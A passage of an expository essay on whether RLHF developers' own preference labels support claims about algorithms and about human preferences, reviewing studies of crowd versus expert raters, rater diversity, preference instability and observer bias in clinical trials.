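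The experiments in *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) do allow this comparison. The team hired about 100 crowdworkers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning, who labeled 2,000 pairs of clips for most of the project's 30 tasks. It trained systems on the crowd's labels and on a simulated teacher's, using three learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) and two main kinds of reward model: the standard design and one that closely followed Preference Transformer, which takes earlier moments into account.

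The table gives average scores over nine sets of walking, hopping and running data, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's.

| Algorithm | Simulated teacher: standard | Simulated teacher: transformer | Crowd: standard | Crowd: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |

With IQL and CQL, the same reward model scored higher whether the labels came from the simulated teacher or the crowd. With TD3BC, the standard model led by 11.5 points with the simulated teacher's labels but trailed by almost 20 with the crowd's. The team ran each experiment only three times and some results varied enormously between runs, so chance may account for part of this reversal.

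Still, it fits the results in the original Preference Transformer paper, where the new design also did better against its rivals with human labels. The crowd's results give some support to that paper's explanation that people notice context a program misses. The support isn't fully independent, because Yuan and colleagues also told their crowdworkers to mark down a robot that was about to fall, even if it had travelled further.

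In other tasks the simulated teacher's labels worked less well than people's. On the Atari game Breakout, a system trained on the simulated teacher's labels scored 3, while one trained on the crowd's scored 33.5. In a simulated left turn across a junction, a car trained on the crowd's labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 52% for one trained on the simulated teacher's labels and 53% for one trained on the hand-written reward function behind those labels.

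The results support the view that it hardly matters whether crowdworkers or experts do the rating. The researchers labeled 300 clips of the left turn themselves and compared the crowd's labels with their own. Agreement rose when crowdworkers saw five worked examples from the researchers, rose again when the team discarded labels from people who did badly on test questions, and finally reached 98%.

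That figure is less surprising given the instructions. A car that reaches the finish beats one that doesn't, and a car that crashes or leaves the road loses to one that does neither. Otherwise the faster car wins, unless the average speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second, in which case the rater may call a tie. When developers can write down a standard that leaves so little to personal taste, outside raters can apply it too, and a test with the developers' labels should give much the same result as one with the outsiders'. Yuan and colleagues didn't check whether the results would match, since they never trained one system on the experts' labels and another on the crowd's.

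### An insider, an acquaintance and two crowds

Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, did train on labels from both insiders and outsiders. In their method, GEAR, a robot explores on its own, and now and then a person looks at two positions it has reached and says which is closer to the goal. The team taught a simulated agent to cross four rooms with narrow doorways, using four separate sets of labels:

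| Who gave the labels | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Experts from the researchers' institution, unconnected with the project | 29 | 752 |
| Crowdworkers | 66 | 445 |
| An acquaintance of the authors with no knowledge of robotics or computer science | 1 | 327 |
| An expert very familiar with the project and the algorithm | 1 | 341 |

The agent learned the task from every set, and Balsells and colleagues reported that labels from non-experts did not make it perform worse. The team also trained two real robots using only crowdworkers' labels. One used 453 labels from 40 people to learn to drive across a furnished room, and the other used 200 labels from 22 people to learn to push an object across a table.

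This is good evidence that GEAR doesn't depend on its developers as raters. Other methods may be more sensitive to who does the rating. GEAR's raters only had to say which position was nearer the goal, a question that has a correct answer and needs no expertise. Wrong answers also do less harm in GEAR than in a method that fits its whole reward model to the labels, because GEAR uses the comparisons only to choose where to explore next and learns the movements from its own experience.

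The team also screened the crowdworkers. Each one first answered four questions with known answers, and the team excluded 12 of the 78 who took part for failing its requirements. In the main comparison with rival methods, a simulated teacher gave all the labels, so the four sets of labels show that GEAR works with different people, but not that its lead over the rivals would be the same with each of them.

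### Sixteen people and two pendulums

Muslimani and Taylor compared two methods using raters other than themselves. Their addition, called SDP, trains the reward model before anyone rates anything. The model learns from 50,000 moments of random, useless movement, all given the lowest reward, so people don't have to use labels to teach it that such movement is bad. The baseline was PEBBLE, a 2021 method whose developers had tested it with their own labels.

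Sixteen people took part in person. Seven taught a robot to swing a pendulum up and balance it, using 40 labels, and 12 taught it to do the same with a pole on a moving cart, using 48; three people did both tasks. Everyone taught the robot both with and without SDP. On each task, the version with SDP was significantly better in either its final score or its average score over training. SDP therefore improved learning with human teachers, as it had with the simulated teacher.

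The participants varied in age and education, but 12 of the 16 worked in AI or machine learning and one in another part of computer science. Only three came from outside the field. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant difference between robots taught by computer scientists and by others, and called this encouraging for use by non-experts. Their figures for the final score, with 95% intervals, show how little three people can establish:

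| Task | Computer scientists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 614 ± 115 | 649 ± 35 |
| Pendulum | 642 ± 238 | 328 ± 408 |

On the pendulum, the outsiders' robots scored about half as much on average. The interval for that group runs from below zero to above 700, so the data are consistent with either no difference or a very large one. Testing the premise would also require checking whether SDP's lead over PEBBLE was as large for the three outsiders as for everyone else, but this comparison covers only the robots trained with SDP.

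The participants had also learned the researchers' standard before they began. They watched examples of good and bad behaviour, did a practice round, and went through written advice with a researcher. The advice included preferring the clip in which the pole had swung higher, and treating a pole spinning in full circles as usually worse than one barely moving. A newcomer might well have thought the spinning pole was making progress. The study is therefore evidence that SDP works for people its developers have coached, most of them from the same field.

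### Why insiders may suit their own method

A developer's labels might work unusually well because the developer labels carefully. Another possible reason is that every method assumes something about how people choose, and the developer may choose that way.

Most methods for teaching robots assume that people prefer the clip in which the robot collects more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with this assumption using two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car narrowly avoids a wall and scrapes its side. The scrape reduces the reward, but the crash doesn't because it happens after the clip ends, so the assumption implies that people prefer the clip of the car that is about to crash.

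Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best ones available. When chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a clip is

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward in the clip + best total possible from the end)

Suppose a car loses 2 points for a scrape and 50 for a crash (the numbers are invented). The first car could have stopped safely, so its best total from the start was 0. It lost nothing during the clip, but now it can't avoid the crash, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. The second car could never have done better than a scrape, so its regret is −2 − (−2 + 0) = 0. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 88% of raters will choose the car about to crash if they follow total reward, and that practically all of them will choose the second car if they follow regret.

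Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in a simple grid-based task and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. Reward functions learned by assuming that people choose based on regret also led to behaviour that fitted people's preferences better. But the researchers point out that their model needs raters who can recognise the best behaviour, which raters with little expertise are less likely to do.

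Developers' labels could fit either assumption better than strangers' labels do. An author who knows that the algorithm adds up reward within a clip may judge only what happens in the clip and ignore the wall just ahead. An author whose algorithm assumes that preferences reflect regret probably knows the best route through the task and can spot every departure from it. Knox and colleagues didn't compare authors with other raters, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

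People's labeling habits can change that much. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make raters follow a chosen assumption without changing what they wanted the robot to achieve. Some raters saw each clip's total reward or regret on the screen. Others were trained to judge by one or the other. Both groups followed the chosen assumption closely. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, significant for some assumptions and settings but not for others.

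If a training session can make strangers label the way an algorithm expects, months of building the algorithm could plausibly do the same to its developer. Developers could also train outside raters before a study so that they label this way too. But the training may not carry over to a new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with two assumptions, and raters failed to follow one of them in the new task, possibly from fatigue.

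Developers also know what the robot can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about a system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. For example, a rater who thinks a robot can recover from a stumble may forgive it, while one who expects it to fall may not. The paper also proves a limit on how much worse the trained system can turn out when raters' beliefs differ from an ideal set, and the limit depends on the size of the difference. Developers have watched the robot fail for months, so their beliefs are probably closer to the truth than a newcomer's.

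### Claims that author ratings can support

One success with an author's labels, such as the 2017 backflips, is enough to show that a person can teach a robot something new by choosing between clips.

Author ratings can also support a comparison between methods, if the author gives each method the same number of labels and repeats the training several times. The result then applies to that author's labels on those tasks. It should extend well to other raters on a task like crossing four rooms, where anyone can see which position is nearer the goal. It is much less secure when the methods make different assumptions about people, as the two reward models in *Uni-RLHF* did. Results from simulated teachers are limited in the same way but are easier for others to check.

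A paper that reports success with 50 labels from an author has not shown that 50 would be enough from a customer, who may make more mistakes. Suppose the author gives the wrong answer 5% of the time and the customer 20%, at random. By the standard formula from information theory, each of the author's labels carries about 0.71 bits of information about the right answer and each of the customer's about 0.28, so the customer would need to give roughly two and a half times as many labels to convey as much.

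As with PEBBLE, author ratings can't show that non-experts can teach a system, but testing this needn't take long. Muslimani and Taylor's study took 19 sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, under 30 hours in total. A team could do most of its development with a simulated teacher and its own labels, then test the best two methods with a similar number of strangers who are given only a plain description of the task. If the same method wins, the team has direct evidence for the assumption behind its other experiments.

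## The case that claims about human preferences need outside raters

The claim that humans prefer a system is about people, so developers' labels are much weaker evidence for it than for a claim about an algorithm, such as that it can learn a backflip from 50 labels.

"Human preferences" means the preferences of some population, which might be a chatbot's users, the adults of a country or everyone the system affects. Developers are a small part of any such population, and an unusual one, because they share a profession, often a workplace, and months of experience with the system. Their labels show what they prefer but not whether anyone else agrees, so even a true claim about the wider population needs outside raters to confirm it.

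Adding more raters reduces errors due to chance, but not errors due to choosing raters whose preferences differ from users'. Suppose (all the numbers are invented) that 40% of a chatbot's users prefer short answers and 60% prefer long ones. A majority of five randomly chosen users will prefer short answers 32% of the time. With 101 users, the chance falls to about 2%. But developers aren't a random sample of users. If 80% of people in their profession prefer short answers, a majority of five developers will prefer them 94% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost always will. Adding more developers therefore makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

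### Opposite lessons from the same answers

The same difference in taste can change what a system learns. In the earlier example, a chatbot's developers pick the shorter of two answers 80% of the time, and its users pick it 40% of the time. A reward model trained on the developers' labels would score the shorter answer 1.39 higher than the longer one, while a model trained on the users' labels would score it 0.41 lower.

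Training then widens the difference. Suppose two systems start equally likely to give either answer, and training favours high scores fairly strongly (β = 3 in the idealised formula). After training, the system trained on developers' labels gives the short answer 98% of the time, and the one trained on users' labels gives it 23%.

If each group then compares the finished systems, choosing at random when both give the same kind of answer, developers prefer the system trained on their own labels 73% of the time and users prefer it 42% of the time. Both groups judged carefully, and both win rates are correct. But a paper that reported 73% as the rate at which "humans" prefer the system would be wrong about its users.

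In other cases the difference between the groups would do little harm. If users picked the short answer 70% of the time, their reward gap would be +0.85, and their labels would push the system in the same direction as the developers'. The argument's practical importance therefore depends on how often most developers prefer one answer and most other people prefer the other.

### The criticisms of 2023

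Three papers from 2023 criticized RLHF on related grounds. They focused mostly on hired raters, but much of their criticism applies more strongly to developers.

Kirk and colleagues objected to how few people were shaping language models. In most of the papers they reviewed, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the system, and in a 2021 project on answering questions with web searches, five people supplied half the feedback. They wrote that it is "dangerous for moral and value judgements with broad societal impacts" to be left to small independent groups.

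They also thought that agreement on goals such as "helpful" and "harmless" was partly an illusion. Almost everyone approves of these words, but people mean different things by them. If "good" is subjective, they argued, researchers who ask how good a summary is should instead ask how good it is for a particular person. A laboratory whose members all understand "helpful" the same way may never notice that it has chosen one of several meanings.

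Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, traced the problem to the method's origins. Reinforcement learning developed around control problems such as balancing a pole, where the machine either succeeds or fails. Researchers then applied much the same mathematics to language, where people want different things and no single answer is best. Even if an author's label is adequate for judging whether a pole is balanced, it may not be adequate for judging a conversation about religion.

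Lambert and colleagues listed questions that developers of reward models should answer. How many people does it take to represent a population? Do preferences expressed at work carry over to a product's users? Does labeling many examples change what a person prefers? All three questions apply to developers who rate their own systems, because they do so at work, in small numbers and often for hours at a time. The paper didn't report experiments that answer these questions.

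In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues separated problems that better practice could solve from those inherent to RLHF. They put the difficulty of finding representative raters in the first group. They cited OpenAI's selection of InstructGPT's raters for agreement with its researchers as an example, and called it a clear selection effect.

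A harder problem is that one reward function can't represent a diverse society. Suppose a company recruits a perfectly representative national sample and finds that 60% of people want a chatbot to give its opinion on a moral question and 40% want it to stay neutral. Standard training will push the chatbot towards giving its opinion. The company could then truthfully say that most people prefer this behaviour, but calling the chatbot "aligned with human preferences" without mentioning the other 40% would be misleading. Outside raters are necessary for an accurate claim about the public, but using them doesn't guarantee that the claim is accurate.

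Preference labels usually leave out how strongly people feel. If 60% of people slightly prefer one answer and 40% find it deeply offensive, the labels will look the same as if the 40% had only slightly preferred the other answer.

### What researchers have done since

Researchers now call the attempt to serve people who disagree "pluralistic alignment." *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with aligning every model to a "Silicon Valley default." Some of this work tries to steer a model towards the values of a particular culture or user, and some collects ratings and stories from people of different backgrounds. The field has grown quickly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites papers from two workshops on the subject in 2026, one of which set a shared task for competing teams.

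Progress on documentation seems to have been slower. Kirk and colleagues recommended attaching an anonymous identifier to every label and publishing information about raters' backgrounds. Casper and colleagues wanted companies to disclose how they chose and trained their raters and how they handled disagreement. Two years later, *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of reward models' bias against African American Language, still found "limited visibility into who is annotating most reward datasets."

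Unless a paper reports who its raters were, readers can't tell whether the people who rated outputs for a reward model came from outside the research team, let alone whether they resembled the public. Better methods for representing disagreement don't help without a record of who disagreed.

### Early evidence from opinion polls

The population argument would matter little in practice if different raters produced much the same system. In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls and compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups.

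Each comparison gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model spread its answers in exactly the same proportions as the group. For example, if a group splits 60/40 in favour of yes on a yes-or-no question, a model that answers yes with 60% probability scores 1, and one that always answers yes scores 0.6.

The table shows results for two OpenAI models. Davinci had learned only from internet text, while OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback.

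| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Santurkar and colleagues described a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. The table shows that text-davinci-003 was further from each of these groups than davinci was, but the gap widened less for liberals and people on high incomes. The gaps widened mainly because text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For example, it expressed almost unanimous approval of Joe Biden, a level of agreement not found even among Democrats. One would expect this pattern if training turns a majority preference into near-certainty.

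It is much less clear whether the raters caused the political shift. The groups whose opinions OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched most closely resembled InstructGPT's raters in some ways. Many of those raters were young and had degrees, and almost none were over 65. But Santurkar and colleagues cautioned that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the data or raters used for its commercial models. Around half of InstructGPT's raters were also Filipino or Bangladeshi, according to Casper and colleagues, so the group wasn't typical of American liberals. A feedback-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, showed no similar shift. The developers' instructions, their choice of raters or other differences in training could all have contributed.

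### Different people choose different models

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) later recorded who gave each rating. The team paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants chose their own subjects, and the team encouraged them to include personal values and controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect." The team gave no guidelines on what made an answer good, so the scores reflect participants' own standards.

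The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Llama-7b fell seven places when the team counted only people in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven places among people in Africa. Some of this could be chance, because rankings also varied a good deal between random groups of 100 people. The ranking also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversation, and claude-2 did the reverse. Developers who test a chatbot on the questions that interest them may therefore prefer a different model than users do, even if both groups would score any given answer the same way.

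PRISM came closest to the position of developers when it simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. The team repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample chosen to match the US population, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and checked how much the whole sample liked that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the whole sample liked less. Groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than representative groups of the same size.

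Groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose models that suited the whole sample better than those chosen by representative groups, but suited non-white participants less well. A developer could cite the better average as proof that a narrow group had served the public well. Without records of participants' ethnicity, no one could see that non-white participants were worse off.

When the most popular model was compared with three others chosen at random, a US participant had a 45% chance of rating it highest. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people would still have preferred a different model.

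PRISM also gives some indication of where it is safest to rely on developers' judgement. Participants broadly agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, with an average score of 54 and answers spread across the scale. People who agree that facts matter can still disagree about which answer is accurate. Evidence can settle that kind of disagreement, but not one about whether an answer on abortion has the right tone.

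### Training on different groups' ratings

PRISM's participants chose among finished models, so their scores don't show whether training on different people's ratings produces a different system. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged answers to questions involving gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

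On average, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Individuals differed far more than these averages suggest. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, and agreement was also fairly low within each group.

The team then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups and repeated the experiment with seven base models. It trained directly on the ratings, without a separate reward model. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results:

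| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with white participants' ratings |
| Female and male | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with women's ratings |

These differences were between three and five percentage points, and all three were statistically significant. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. For emotional awareness, training on everyone's ratings raised the score by only 0.083, and the difference between liberals' and conservatives' ratings was more than half that.

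How researchers combined the ratings mattered at least as much as who gave them. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when Ali and colleagues kept every rating, but by 0.158 when they kept only the majority view. That gap is more than twice the gap between men's and women's ratings. A developer who carefully recruits a cross-section of the public can therefore lose much of the benefit by reducing their ratings to a majority vote.

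GPT-4o-mini supplied the definition of emotional awareness in the final scoring, and its standard may be closer to one group's than to another's, so the results don't mean that liberals or white people are better raters. The team found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' standard may also be closer to one group's. To learn whether conservatives prefer the model trained on conservatives' ratings, one would have to ask them. The study is good evidence that a model picks up differences between its raters, at least on questions involving gender.

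### How far developers differ from other people

The groups in these studies differ by country, sex, politics or ethnicity, and none is made up of developers. Other studies compare developers with outsiders directly, but in the clearest comparisons the outsiders are hired raters rather than a cross-section of the public.

Agreement between researchers and crowdworkers varies widely. The LIMA researchers agreed with crowdworkers 81% of the time, with partial credit for ties. In a simulated driving task with detailed rules, agreement reached 98%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, where guessing would give 50%.

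Anthropic had largely let these crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The low agreement may therefore be what happens when developers don't impose their own standard, or it may come from ordinary mistakes. If researchers and crowdworkers shared one standard but each followed it only three-quarters of the time, they would also agree on about 63% of comparisons. Some of the crowdworkers' choices clearly were mistakes, since they often preferred answers with broken web links, which few users would want.

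If developers and a large outside group each labeled the same pairs several times, the results would help show whether their disagreements come from random mistakes or different tastes. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out, while a lasting difference in taste would remain.

### Outside raters can be unusual too

Defenders of developer ratings can reply that hired raters don't represent humanity either. In Anthropic's 2022 project, for example, the researchers noticed that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data. If that share held for all 140,000 or so comparisons in the main dataset, each of the 20 made about 5,600 choices on average, so one person's dislike of exclamation marks could affect 4% of the labels.

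Like OpenAI, Anthropic selected its raters, but it did so by checking how well they wrote and how varied their conversations with the model were, on the theory that interesting writers would be better judges. It didn't require them to agree with its researchers about which answers were better. This left more room for views the researchers didn't share, but good writers who enjoy long conversations with a chatbot are still an unusual group. The raters Anthropic recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who supplied most of the data, were also all in the United States.

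The reply is correct, but it doesn't support the claims of researchers who rate their own systems, because five authors can't establish what humans prefer if 20 crowdworkers can't. It does show that "outside" and "representative" are separate requirements. Outside raters have no part in the project, so their approval is at least evidence that the system appeals to someone other than its makers. A claim about the public also needs raters who resemble the public in the ways that affect their choices.

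A claim about human preferences should be no broader than the sample of raters behind it. A team that builds a tool for radiologists can ask radiologists from several hospitals and make a claim about radiologists. Most studies don't need to sample the whole world, and few can. Even PRISM, which made unusual efforts to recruit widely, included only English speakers on one paid research platform, and it acknowledges that its participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

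### Whether labels reflect preferences at all

A deeper objection applies to every kind of rater. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often have no settled preference about the outputs they rate. Survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and sometimes give a different answer a few months later. A rater who must choose between two outputs may do the same.

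The team searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful a request to a chatbot was. About 20% of the repeated ratings in PRISM differed by at least 15 points out of 100, as did about 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant gave identical exchanges of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms participant gave the maximum harm score to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and zero to another that meant nearly the same thing.

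The more consistent PluriHarms participants rated requests as more harmful, by about 13 points on average, so a bigger sample would not cancel out such inconsistencies as it largely would if they were random. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent people, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Even with a representative sample, a company's results could therefore depend on how it cleaned the data.

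The cleaned data may not be better. Someone who gives every request the maximum score is perfectly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale itself. Removing inconsistent raters could also remove people who see arguments on both sides. Selecting raters for agreement with developers has a similar problem, since a filter meant to remove carelessness can also remove a point of view. The team left open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

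Developers have usually thought hard about what makes a good answer and may choose more consistently than a stranger. That would be an advantage in applying the developers' own standard, but it doesn't help support a claim about what other people prefer. If the public has no settled view on a question, the accurate finding is that it has none, and a developer's firm opinion can't replace that finding.

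The objection also has limits. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many labels probably reflect stable preferences, particularly when one output is clearly better than the other. They also suggest an inexpensive check: showing raters a few of the same items twice. If raters contradict themselves, researchers have a warning before they claim that "humans prefer" the system.

Repeating items may not reveal that raters understand a question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, yet both may answer consistently. Developers are especially likely to miss this, because colleagues who have discussed a project for months have probably settled on one meaning. Interviewing a few outsiders about how they understood the question would be a simple way to check.

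### Public input and the final say

Some companies have gone beyond hiring raters and asked members of the public how their models should behave. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic tried to align a language model with public input. The PRISM paper cites the project when noting that people who deliberate in a group may reach different conclusions from people who answer alone. Anthropic kept control of the principles for its commercial models, and wrote the constitution it published for Claude in 2026 itself, with comments from outside reviewers.

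OpenAI ran a larger exercise two years after Anthropic's project. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its own guidelines, the Model Spec. The participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to the disagreements. This is a rare test of a developer's written standard against outsiders' views, and the result gives some support to the idea that the two seldom conflict.

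However, OpenAI chose the test questions. In a follow-up post, it explains that it built them around principles in its Model Spec that people might reasonably see differently, such as fairness and the presentation of opposing views. This helped find disagreement about those principles, but it was a poor way to discover concerns that the Model Spec didn't cover. Participants could write their own criteria for a good answer, which partly made up for this. But no other participant saw them, so the survey couldn't show whether one person's concern was widely shared.

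OpenAI also kept the final say. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback on a document the company maintains. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI treated the public's views as evidence about what its models should do. To give the public authority, it would have had to commit in advance to following the result, at least on some questions.

A company might refuse what a majority asks for because it is illegal or dangerous, and the company would still be responsible for the consequences. But Casper and colleagues observe that although democracies fail to satisfy everyone, people tend to accept their decisions more readily than those of less democratic systems. A company can't expect the same acceptance from holding a survey if it can overrule every result.

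Who has the final say matters much less for a factual claim about preferences. A poll can accurately measure what voters want even if the government ignores it. Similarly, OpenAI's survey can support a claim about how far its participants agreed with the Model Spec, even though the company decided what to change. The strength of that claim depends mainly on who took part, who wrote the questions and whether participants had a real chance to disagree.

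## Whether ratings by interested insiders are biased and repeatable

Developers who rate their own system may favour it, knowingly or not. A panel of three or four raters may also reach a result that another panel would reverse. Collecting more labels from the same people fixes neither problem. Hiding which system is which can stop favouritism, but it doesn't make a small panel's result more repeatable. Recruiting more raters can help with that, but even 300 raters may all favour the same system.

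### How recognition creates a lead

Take two chatbots that are equally good, so that a fair comparison would come out at 50%. The raters built one of them. The test hides the names, but the raters know how their own system writes and recognise it in 30% of the pairs. When they do, they choose it 70% of the time. In the remaining pairs they are as likely to choose one as the other. Their system's win rate (all these numbers are invented) is

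0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.56

Nobody has cheated, and on average only six verdicts in every 100 have changed, which raises the system's expected win rate from 50% to 56%. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 46% to 66%, and a careful team would report no clear difference. With 1,000, it runs from 53% to 59%, and the same team would report a significant win for a system that is no better than its rival. Ten thousand would narrow the interval to between 55% and 57%, but the bias would remain. Recruiting more raters from the same project wouldn't remove it either, because they recognise the system too.

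Published leads can be about this small. Scheurer and colleagues trained a model on written comments, and it had a win rate of 57% in one author's ratings. There is no evidence that this author recognised or favoured the model, but favouritism as mild as in the example would be enough to produce almost the whole lead.

### Doctors who knew the treatment

Medical researchers have measured this kind of bias because many trials rely on an assessor to judge whether a patient has improved, and the assessor may know which treatment the patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 randomised trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most of the outcomes were subjective, such as whether a wound had healed.

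They compared the results using odds ratios, which divide the odds of failure under the new treatment by the odds under the old one. A lower ratio favours the new treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors, an exaggeration of 36%. If the old treatment fails in half of patients and blinded assessors find that the new one fails in a third, the odds ratio is 0.5. Unblinded assessors with the average bias would report 0.32, equivalent to the new treatment failing in only about a quarter of patients.

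The unblinded assessors favored the new treatment, recording 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among patients on the old treatment and 35% fewer among patients on the new one. Even so, the two kinds of assessor agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, and changing the verdict on about 3% of patients would have removed the bias. A similar bias could exist in the LIMA study despite the high agreement between authors and crowdworkers.

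The bias also varied widely between trials, and in some it was reversed. In a trial of treatments for an eye infection, unblinded assessors seem to have favoured the established intravenous drug over the new oral version. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using 36% as a standard correction, and subtracting a fixed number of points from an author-rated win rate would be unsafe for the same reason.

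They also scored how involved the unblinded assessors were in each trial, as a rough guide to how much the assessors wanted the treatment to succeed. They found no significant link between this score and the size of the bias. This is mildly reassuring about developer-raters, though 21 trials are too few to rule out a link.

### Conflicting results on blinding

A larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, including Hróbjartsson, 2020), compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments and found no bias on average. For observer-reported subjective outcomes, the ratio of estimated treatment effects was 1.01, where 1 means no difference.

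The two studies used different designs. Separate trials differ in their patients, their size and how carefully they are run in other respects, and any of these differences could hide a bias or make one appear where there is none. Most of them disappear when a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patient. Hróbjartsson, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, calls this the more reliable approach. In *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of such research, the results also differed by design. Unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits in all three studies of trials that had used both blinded and unblinded assessors. Four studies that compared separate trials, and mixed objective outcomes with subjective ones, found a negligible difference.

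Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, later pooled the available research and arrived at a smaller figure for comparisons within the same trials:

| Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same trials, 21 trials (Hróbjartsson and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Same trials, 83 trials (Pitre and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
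| Separate trials, 46 meta-analyses (Moustgaard and colleagues) | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

The comparisons within trials are more convincing, so the bias is probably real, but its average size may be closer to 14% than 36%. Moustgaard and colleagues thought their result could reflect the limits of their method, and recommended that trials continue to use blinding.

This is good reason to expect some bias in preference labels, but a poor guide to its size. Like the unblinded doctors, developers who compare chatbots make subjective judgements while hoping for a particular result. But an unblinded doctor knows every patient's treatment, whereas a developer in a blinded test recognises only some outputs. A trial's result can also depend on a small difference in the number of failures, so a few changed verdicts can distort it badly. In a win rate, every pair counts equally, so changing three verdicts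 in 100 moves the result by three points, which could reverse a 51% to 49% result but not an 80% to 20% one.

The medical evidence also applies mainly to evaluation ratings, since training labels often involve no rival system.

### Favouring the interviewer's product

Raters with no stake in a system may still favour it to please the person who built it. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) tested this in *"Yours is Better!"* with 450 men in Bangalore, India, who were either students at an elite scientific institute or drivers of auto rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis).

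In the first experiment, an interviewer showed each of 200 men the same video in the same player on two identical phones, but said that one phone used her new video player. She asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. 103 men chose the phone said to have her player, 41 chose the other and 56 saw no difference. If each "same" counts as half a win, her supposed player had a win rate of 66%.

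The size of the effect depended on who was asking whom:

| Participants and interviewer | Chose hers | Chose the other | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreign interviewer with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 |

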